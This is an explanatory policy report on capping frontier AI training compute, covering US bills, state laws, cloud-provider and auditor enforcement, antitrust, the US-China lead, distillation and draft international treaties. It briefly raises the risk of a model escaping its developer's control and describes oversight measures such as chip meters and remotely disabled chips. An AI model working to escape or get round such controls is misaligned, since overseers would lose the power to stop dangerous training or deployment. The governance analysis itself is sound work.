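Anthropic's draft bill would give the government much less power to intervene. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could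 make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The criticism seems fair, since the government halted access to two models in June without having to meet such a test.

Six weeks after the draft leaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that his 30 November outline would let the authorities block training when a model's abilities pass certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Both rules depend on what a model can do, so an authority would have to test models as well as count FLOP.

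A limit on chips has better prospects in the short run. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support adding export restrictions to the annual defence bill. These restrictions would limit foreign buyers but not training in the United States.

### State laws and data-centre permits

American states have moved faster than Congress, but their main laws require transparency and audits and do not limit training compute. Tam's *United States* compares these laws. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

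A state could pass its own cap, but developers could move their training to another state, and Congress could override the law. The original FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Such an override now looks less likely. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, and Amodei's November outline also treats federal rules as a minimum.

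States and towns have direct power over where chips can go, because data centres need land, permits and electricity. In November 2026, voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, according to Landes, or more than 40, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. If enough places refused new sites, the effect would resemble a limit on chip supply.

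### Cloud providers and data-centre operators

A company that rents out chips can cut off a customer and stop a training run faster than any court could. Its billing records show how much computing each customer uses. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that internet traffic also hints at the kind of work being done. Chips running a model for the public constantly exchange data with the internet, while chips training a model mostly read data stored nearby.

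These billing records are enough for a first check on a compute cap, though they do not show batch size. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so a customer who has bought fewer cannot have completed such a run with that provider alone. The provider would need to look more closely only at its largest customers. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield likewise recommend identity checks only for direct buyers of very large amounts of computing.

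No general American law requires cloud providers to look for large domestic training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for them to check customers' identities, mainly to find foreign developers, but President Trump revoked it. A new law would have to specify how large a training run must be before a provider has to report the customer, and when the provider must cut the customer off. It would also have to protect providers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith.

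Many providers would also be policing themselves or their partners. Amazon rents out computing power and develops its own models, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield found that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had a partnership with a large American computing provider. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that a company may own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Under her plan, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a federal charter, and Congress would have to approve the charters of those worth $1 billion or more. She wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, but the separation would also make cloud providers more credible enforcers. The plan isn't yet a bill, and it doesn't define an AI company.

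### Outside auditors

Auditors who work inside a developer can see what a cloud provider cannot, including the number of tokens in each update. Anthropic has committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks, as Holland & Knight explain. Bank supervisors have more power, though, because they work for the government and can order a bank to change its behaviour. Evaluators at an AI company have only the access it grants them, and they can do little about a breach except report it.

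The bills in Congress would strengthen them in different ways. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. The FRONTIER Act would license competing private organisations, and the government could revoke the licences of those that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

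An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. This is probably less of a problem for counting something than for judging a risk, because a second auditor can repeat the count. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as one option, that outside assessors enforce a maximum risk, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe. Two honest assessors could differ widely in their estimates of that risk. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Adding up chip-hours doesn't get harder for that reason, although auditors would still have to agree on which chip-hours to include.

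Speed may be a bigger problem. Anthropic's draft gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. In that time, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization could finish ten runs of 10^24 FLOP, one after another. The same chips would need 29 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which leaves time for a report and a court hearing. Enforcing a low cap would require auditors who could stop a run themselves or who approved each run before it started.

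### Legal obstacles

Any of these enforcers would have to inspect private companies' computers. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who the verifiers would be, how they would secure the information they collect, and whether collecting it would violate privacy or expose trade secrets. They recommend that a meter on a chip record only a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, and never the training data.

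American courts have not settled whether the government could force a company to build or open such a meter. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help unlock an iPhone that had belonged to a suspected terrorist in San Bernardino. Apple fought the demand, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute. Bernabei and colleagues expect similar resistance to compulsory monitoring on chips. But they think large AI companies may cooperate more readily than Apple did, since many have already promised to share safety information with the government.

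An agency that relies on an old statute may also find its authority disputed, as BIS has over its power to control rented computing. A clear act of Congress would reduce that risk but would also give officials a new power they could abuse. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield worry that companies could capture the regulator, or that officials could use control over computing for political ends. They recommend public consultation on rules, appeals to the courts, an internal inspector general and regular reviews of any threshold. One of their more speculative ideas is a digital lock that would let a risky training run start only if several parties agreed, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them.

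### Limits that developers set for themselves

A developer can limit its own training without a new law. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next leading model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If the largest training runs double in size every six months, they grow by about 17% in six weeks, so the delay sets Anthropic back only slightly. A longer delay would set it back further if competitors kept training.

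On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a joint slowdown in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Holland & Knight, the proposal has three steps. Companies would first admit independent evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits, which could cover the amount of training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. The last step would bring in other governments, including undemocratic ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call the same day.

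The second step could include a private compute cap, and a limit on batch size would fit under the structure of training runs. Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document about internal controls and audits that limits neither chips nor compute. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls. They use the firmer word "will" only to promise regular meetings on standards. The committee's own agreements with companies must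 by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and the accord by itself is none of these.

The White House has since tried to give the accord more substance. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the developers comply and someone later sets a limit on training, the auditors could check whether it is being followed.

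### Why a joint limit may break antitrust law

Competitors that agreed to limit their training could be breaking the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

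Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. If so, the companies probably could not defend it on safety grounds. The Supreme Court rejected such a defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that price competition between its members would lead to dangerous work. Companies could instead promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each free to set its own timetable. Holland & Knight think a court would view that very differently, but it would not limit training.

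Existing exemptions give only partial protection from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research, and a 2014 policy statement offers reassurance to companies sharing technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

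AI companies have therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the companies' request "moat-digging" because he fears that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

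Other officials think companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Its current head, Stanley Woodward, has invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns. The department can also review a proposed agreement in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it. Such a review would help companies that want to share test results or warn each other of attacks, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether they may agree on a maximum amount of training compute.

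European competition law raises a similar problem. Huijts thinks companies could discuss common safety standards under Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty if the standards do not make it harder for other companies to enter the market or expand. A limit designed to reduce output or protect incumbents would be much riskier legally.

If a legislature or regulator set the limit, companies would be obeying a rule instead of an agreement among themselves, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Whether the limit protected the leaders, as Ferguson worries, would then depend on its design. The same compute cap for every company would restrict the richest developers first and let smaller ones catch up. A rule that let each company grow by the same percentage would preserve the leaders' advantage, and they might well prefer it.

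## What happens if one country limits training alone?

A legislature that limits its own developers usually has little power over foreign ones. Critics of acting alone argue that foreign rivals would keep training, that developers would move their training to countries without a limit, and that the country with the limit would lose its lead and then its influence over how others use AI. The debate is mostly about the United States and China. According to Epoch AI's index of general ability, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023.

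### Slowing one's own developers or slowing rivals

A compute cap on American developers and a ban on selling chips to Chinese ones both limit training, but they have opposite effects on the American lead. The export controls described earlier already seem to be slowing some Chinese companies. Tencent's president told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Ahmed (2026) says in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

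A government can also combine limits on its own developers with restrictions on a rival's access to computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. If the United States cut off both, China would lose a little over 40% of its supply. American developers could then give up the same share of their computing power without changing the ratio between the two countries.

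In practice, the United States would probably not cut off all of China's access to AI chips. A consultant quoted by Hindustan Times thinks middlemen could lease chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and Chinese companies have reportedly stockpiled many Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong.

### How large the American lead is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. The AI Futures Project expects an American lead of only three to six months. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

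These figures depend on which models and tests researchers compare. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the lead. The choice of tests can make the lead look smaller. Some benchmark results put Moonshot's Kimi K3 level with American models released only weeks before it, but scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that these results are misleading.

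A lead of a few months can make a considerable difference to what a model can do. scaling01 reports that the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model with a seven-month lead can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long.

None of these figures shows what would happen if the leader slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the abilities Chinese developers could achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from those they get from the United States through smuggled chips, stolen secrets, training materials bought from American suppliers, and help from American models with research. If the second group is large, Chinese progress would slow when American progress did.

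### How much China gains by following

A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis tries to estimate that effect. It combines earlier work by the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of Carnegie and others on how the United States might slow down with IFP's estimate of how much China gains from distillation.

IFP first calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI abilities have grown with compute in the past, this alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

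ChinaTalk thinks the gain is somewhat larger and prefers the word "drafting", as when a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A Chinese developer can copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. It can also wait a few months and buy the same training data and reinforcement learning tasks for much less. This is the basis for ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help, instead of six or seven.

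Some of the best evidence of copying concerns programming. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese distillers had carried out about 16 million exchanges with its models. About 13 million came from a campaign by the developer MiniMax that focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely by itself. In September, it described a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such copying, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models.

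Chinese developers might rely less on copying if they were unusually good at saving compute. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But Epoch's Anson Ho, whom ChinaTalk cites, sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to find better methods faster, because developers with many chips can run more experiments. American developers can also adopt the efficient methods that Chinese developers publish.

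The gain from distillation may already be shrinking. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and flagging suspicious requests has, on early evidence, cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But Chinese resellers offer access through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and the models' answers. Even when the reasoning is hidden, a developer can see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, run tests to find which code works, and train on the successful examples. The think tank CNAS (2026) also points out that many developers use distillation legitimately and that OpenAI sells tools for it, so companies can't simply ban it.

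Supporters of a slowdown sometimes count the effect of distillation twice. If American companies block it completely, their lead should grow towards 13 months, which gives them more room to slow down. But an American slowdown would then slow Chinese developers less, because they would already be relying on their own work.

### What a cut in compute would cost

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the United States restricts inputs to AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that American developers would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. The main reason, as explained earlier, is that each further step in ability requires multiplying the amount of compute.

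IFP's figures allow a rough calculation. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, and if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

This implies that frontier training compute, adjusted for better methods, grows about thirteenfold a year. That fits the rates given earlier, because training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, which together make 12- to 15-fold growth.

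Suppose American developers give up half their compute. The compute ratio falls from 16 to 8, and their lead without copying falls from 13 months to 9.75. The remaining lead depends on how much Chinese developers recover by copying. If they still recover half, as IFP estimates they do now, they also slow somewhat. If they keep recovering a full 6.5 months, they don't slow at all.

| Compute given up | American delay (months) | Lead left if China recovers half | Resulting Chinese delay | Lead left if China recovers 6.5 months |
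|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Half | 3.3 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |

In the more favourable case, even a cut of three-quarters leaves some lead. It also delays the Chinese models by about three months, so a limit in only one country gives the whole world some extra time. In the less favourable case, the same cut uses up the whole lead and the Chinese models are not delayed.

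The result is sensitive to the starting ratio. The AI Futures Project discusses a scenario in which the United States has five times China's compute, but these are national totals, divided among many companies in each country. If the relevant ratio is 5, the formula gives a lead of 7.5 months without any copying, and a cut of three-quarters reduces it to about one month.

The formula also assumes that methods keep improving at the usual pace, which is doubtful if the cut falls on research. By this formula, Larsen and Dean's stricter cap on capabilities research would set a company back about seven months, while they estimate a one-year delay. If fewer experiments also mean fewer discoveries, the loss would keep growing while the limit lasted.

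A fixed compute cap would be harder for one country to sustain alone than a cut in each company's compute, because a company that gives up half can still expand afterwards. If a cap held American training runs at the size of today's largest, only better methods would improve American models. If those methods improved threefold each year, the models would advance at about 43% of their previous pace. Chinese developers who kept up their own pace would close a gap of 6.5 months in a little under a year.

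A very low cap would set American developers back much further. The largest current runs use perhaps 600 to 1,000 times as much compute as MIRI's proposed international limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow. By the same calculation, if the United States adopted that limit alone, a new American model would be about two and a half years behind what its developer could otherwise build. A batch limit would also be poorly suited to one country acting alone, because it mainly slows developers with enough chips to use very large batches, and most of those developers are American.

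### Could China speed up?

Critics of a slowdown also point to advantages that could let China accelerate. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* examines several and finds most irrelevant to a slowdown of limited length. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power doesn't help a developer without the chips to use it. Chinese manufacturers are also still struggling to produce memory. Only a fifth of CXMT's new high-bandwidth memory is usable, according to Hindustan Times.

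Qian is also unconvinced that China has an advantage in data. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Training after pretraining needs specialised material, and the Chinese industry that produces it is much less developed. This later stage now matters more. SemiAnalysis projects that it will use 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

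The evidence seems good enough to reject the idea that China would suddenly race ahead during a slowdown of a few months. It is much less informative about a slowdown of several years, in which Chinese chip factories would have time to improve.

### Delaying release instead

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep training at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk estimates that this would roughly preserve the real gap between American and Chinese models and might widen it, because Chinese developers would have older American models to learn from.

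Suppose American companies have a seven-month lead and have been releasing each model as soon as it is ready, but now hold each one back for six months. If Chinese developers depend entirely on released models, they will eventually fall 13 months behind the best American model, though they will still be seven months behind the best released one. If they don't depend on American releases at all, they will stay seven months behind the best model but be only one month behind the best released one, so the lead would look much smaller to customers and voters even though it hadn't changed.

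ChinaTalk expects such a delay to hurt American companies' business, but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese developers. The delay also seems closer to the current direction of American policy than a compute limit. But as ChinaTalk acknowledges, it doesn't slow the growth of models' abilities inside a company. It also would have done little to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, which mostly involved an unreleased model.

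### Would developers move their training abroad?

After the United States restricted chip exports, Chinese companies moved training abroad by renting chips there. American developers could try the same if a US limit on training covered only data centres in the United States.

Legislators could apply the limit to a company's training abroad as well as at home. The US rule on overseas data centres already works this way for Chinese customers. To avoid such a limit, an American developer would have to become a foreign company. Even then it would probably want American-designed chips, and the US government could refuse to license them.

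Researchers can move more easily than companies. However, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to a study Qian cites. Salaries at Chinese companies are roughly an eighth of those at American ones, and a shortage of chips leaves researchers there less free to try new ideas.

These figures come from a period without limits on American training, when plentiful compute gave researchers a reason to stay. A Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times worries that engineers will leave China for places with more computing power, and the same could happen in the United States if a limit left researchers with few chips. A cap on the compute used in a single run would be less likely to drive them away, because companies would still have their chips for smaller experiments. The greatest risk is probably that researchers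 would move to a third country with money, chips and no limit, which could offer them more than China can.

### Would a smaller lead mean less influence?

Anthropic argues that democracies need to lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms. A few months' lead in the best model is only one source of that influence. American companies also earn far more, with China's top six AI companies together making about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. If American companies moved chips from research to serving customers, as Larsen and Dean propose, they could serve more people while training more slowly.

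China has other strengths. Most of its developers let anyone download their best models for free, which has made the models popular abroad, including in the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of following the frontier closely, and says China is most likely to dominate in applications because it already builds factories and infrastructure well. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) also finds China ahead in physical AI, such as robots, and argues that the idea of a single race is too simple.

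Some argue that if economic and military power come mainly from applying AI, the exact size of a country's lead in training matters less, and the country can give up some of it without much harm. Others fear that the United States would be giving up its lead in the one area where it is clearly ahead.

### Political resistance to slowing down

President Trump has taken the second view. Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) reports that he responded on 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace. Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the authorities could put "guardrails" on AI but said "a lot of negative forces" were raising problems that would never happen.

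The next day Trump called the concerns "a hoax" in a phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang at a conference. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also describes his suspicion of companies that ask for rules that could ruin them. Sacks accused Amodei of trying to use regulation to hold back newer competitors, and added that companies worried about their own models could slow down without anyone's permission.

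The objection about China has support beyond the White House. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said staying ahead was important, though he also wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they make.

Amodei shares part of this worry. In a passage Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore wants to combine a slower pace with limits on others, including chip controls and stronger protection against theft and distillation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

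In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes for "an extra year or two" to make AI safer. If the US lead over China is seven to nine months, the United States can't get even one extra year without falling behind, unless Chinese developers also slow down or tighter controls widen the gap first. ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months without American help would allow about a year, with very little margin for error.

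Supporters of a larger lead also have no clear idea of how large it should be. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. She suspects that fear of China would persist however large the lead became, and that "get ahead first" would always be an argument against regulation. A law could avoid this by stating in advance the lead at which a slowdown would begin and the point at which it would end. Officials would still have to estimate the lead, which experts currently put at anywhere from three to nine months.

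Chinese experts raise a different objection in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published by the state newspaper *Global Times*. They see both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China and preserve American dominance. They call for more coordination between the major economies and warn that the rivalry could split the global AI supply chain.

This interpretation has some basis, since Amodei openly wants the democracies' lead to be as large as possible, but it leaves out his concern about losing control of AI, including American models. Still, it suggests that Beijing would be unlikely to respond to an American slowdown with restraint if tighter chip controls came with it. Supporters of acting alone therefore need to rely on China being unable to maintain its pace rather than on its goodwill.

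### Countries without leading developers

A country with no leading AI developer risks much less by limiting training, but its limit also achieves less. If Malaysia banned training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the foreign companies that rent its data centres could still use them for smaller runs or to serve customers, but would look for chips in another country for larger runs. Malaysia would lose some investment, construction work and tax revenue, and the models would probably still appear, perhaps a little later.

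A training limit in one country would mostly affect where companies build their data centres. It could have a larger effect when suitable sites are scarce. Each additional country that refused to host large runs would make it harder for a developer such as Moonshot to replace the capacity it loses in South-east Asia.

Some governments have influence even without a leading AI developer. The Netherlands and Taiwan have it through the chip supply chain, and the European Union has it through its market. A small country with neither a large market nor a role in the chip supply chain can still refuse to host training it considers dangerous, but a determined developer could train elsewhere unless the other possible hosts also refused.

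## What would an agreement between countries add, and who would enforce it?

An agreement could bring in other countries that could host training, and let the United States and China slow down together so that neither lost ground to the other. But each government would have to believe that the other was keeping to the limit, and no court could force either to comply. No countries have yet agreed to limit training, so the evidence comes from draft treaties, the history of arms control and a few months of talks between Washington and Beijing.

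### When keeping to a limit pays

Suppose two countries have agreed on a compute cap, and each can either keep to it or secretly train above it. In this invented example, each country gets 3 points if both keep to the cap and 1 point if they race openly. If only one exceeds the cap, it gets 4 points and the other gets 0. If inspectors discover a breach in time, the agreement collapses into an open race and both countries get 1 point.

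| Country A | Country B | A's points without detection | A's average points if inspectors catch 80% of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cap | Keeps the cap | 3 | 3 |
| Breaks the cap | Keeps the cap | 4 | 1.6 |
| Keeps the cap | Breaks the cap | 0 | 0.8 |
| Breaks the cap | Breaks the cap | 1 | 1 |

Without detection, A and B each do better by breaking the cap whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point instead of 3. With an 80% chance of detection, A gets 3 points if both keep the cap, and an average of 1.6 if it cheats while B keeps it. If p is the chance of detection, cheating on a country that keeps the cap gives an average of 4 − 3p points, so keeping the cap is better when p is above one third. A penalty of 2 points for getting caught would lower that threshold to one fifth.

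If its rival is sure to cheat, A still does better by breaking the cap (1 point) than by keeping it (0.8). Each side therefore needs some confidence at the start that the other will comply. Detection also can't help if a government would rather race than have both sides stop. If A expected to win an open race and valued that race at 3.5 points, it would break the cap even if inspectors caught every breach. President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" puts the United States close to this position.

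### Two draft agreements

The older draft treaty for a global compute cap, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, is short and open to every country. It would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two countries could bring it into force even if neither had a leading AI developer. Like MIRI's proposal, it forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but it also forbids possessing or using the resulting models. Taken literally, that would outlaw every downloaded copy of Llama 3 405B, and no government could collect them all.

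MIRI's much longer draft, published as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows people to keep using such models because stopping that use is not feasible. The United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most, would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A Coalition Technical Body under a director-general would coordinate the inspections and propose changes to the rules.

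| Question | Older draft treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | Governments report their own chips; members negotiate an inspection agency later | US and Chinese inspectors, coordinated by the technical body |
| Who deals with a suspected breach? | The UN Security Council receives reports; members negotiate over disputes | Members, through a dispute process; the United States and China also verify and enforce separately |
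| What penalties follow? | None listed | Sanctions and visa bans, then action to disrupt the project |
| What happens to countries outside? | No special rules | They lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| Who revises the limits? | A yearly conference in Geneva, and later the agency | The technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |

### Inspections and vetoes

Under the older draft, countries would promise to negotiate in good faith over an agency and over access for independent investigators. Until those negotiations succeeded, each country would largely check its own compliance. Even before the agency existed, every country would have to prepare and regularly test a plan for stopping an illegal training run and for withdrawing access to a dangerous model.

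MIRI's draft gives members 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and submit a register. The chips could stay in private hands. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A country couldn't spread its chips over more sites than inspectors could monitor.

The cap would apply from the first day, but the register would come four months later. In that time, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four hundred times the cap. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version that would cover sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would bring the most dangerous sites under control sooner, but it would give the owners of smaller sites more time to hide them.

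Runs below the cap but above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The developer would have to show the inspectors all its code and training data, but they could not take away any storage devices. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American university from training a mid-sized model, and either inspector could stop a French university. The requirement would give both countries strong assurance, but also many opportunities to obstruct each other for reasons unrelated to safety.

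The Executive Council would approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. Since the council acts only by consensus, either power could apparently block a visit to its own territory. The other power's intelligence agencies would then have to find the evidence, and the draft expressly allows both countries to run their own searches.

A breach would be easier to prove under a limit on training compute than under a limit on capabilities research, where an auditor has to judge what the work is for. MIRI's draft agreement counts any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would only need to show how much computation took place.

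### Penalties between great powers

Under the older draft, reports of suspected violations go to the UN Security Council. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto there, so the council could not act against any of them. It could act against a smaller country that none of the five wanted to protect.

Under MIRI's draft, members would begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, Scher and colleagues would let countries use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. They cite past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements. Other members would promise to help with reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not to obstruct them. Gathering the chips in known places would make them easier to disable. The draft also allows for chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely if it could no longer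 verify how their owner was using them.

Such threats are credible against a small state, but much less so against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and can veto the council's decisions. If either broke the agreement, the main penalty would be that the other started training again, as in the payoff example. An agreement between them would therefore last only as long as each thought that returning to the race would be worse.

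### Countries that stay outside

A deal between only the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect most governments to join once the United States and China have, partly to get access to chips.

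Requests to buy AI chips from member countries would be approved by default for other members and refused by default for outsiders. Outsiders would also need authorisation to buy other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, at least at first.

This would probably put more pressure on a country that refused to join than American export controls can today. A country that cannot buy from Nvidia may now turn to Huawei, but if China joined the agreement, that option would be gone too. The pressure would weaken if a country outside the agreement built its own chip industry, which is why MIRI's draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Even a sale of that equipment between members would need the consent of the whole Executive Council.

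The same rules would largely end American controls on selling AI chips to China. That may be the most attractive part of the agreement for Beijing and one of the largest concessions for Washington. The United States could still veto sales of advanced lithography machines to China, but it would give up the advantage in computing power that accounts for much of its lead in AI. Scher and colleagues list losing that lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

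The council could also set a production quota on the number of AI chips that the world's factories make each year, so that no member could stockpile chips and then withdraw from the agreement. The technical body could restrict the speed of links between chips, which is the closest MIRI's draft comes to a limit on batch size.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it would be especially difficult to include in an agreement because China claims it and most countries do not recognise it as a state. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

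### Changing the limits

Members would need to keep lowering the cap as training methods improve. The older draft provides for a conference at least once a year. In MIRI's draft, the director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either power could refuse approval.

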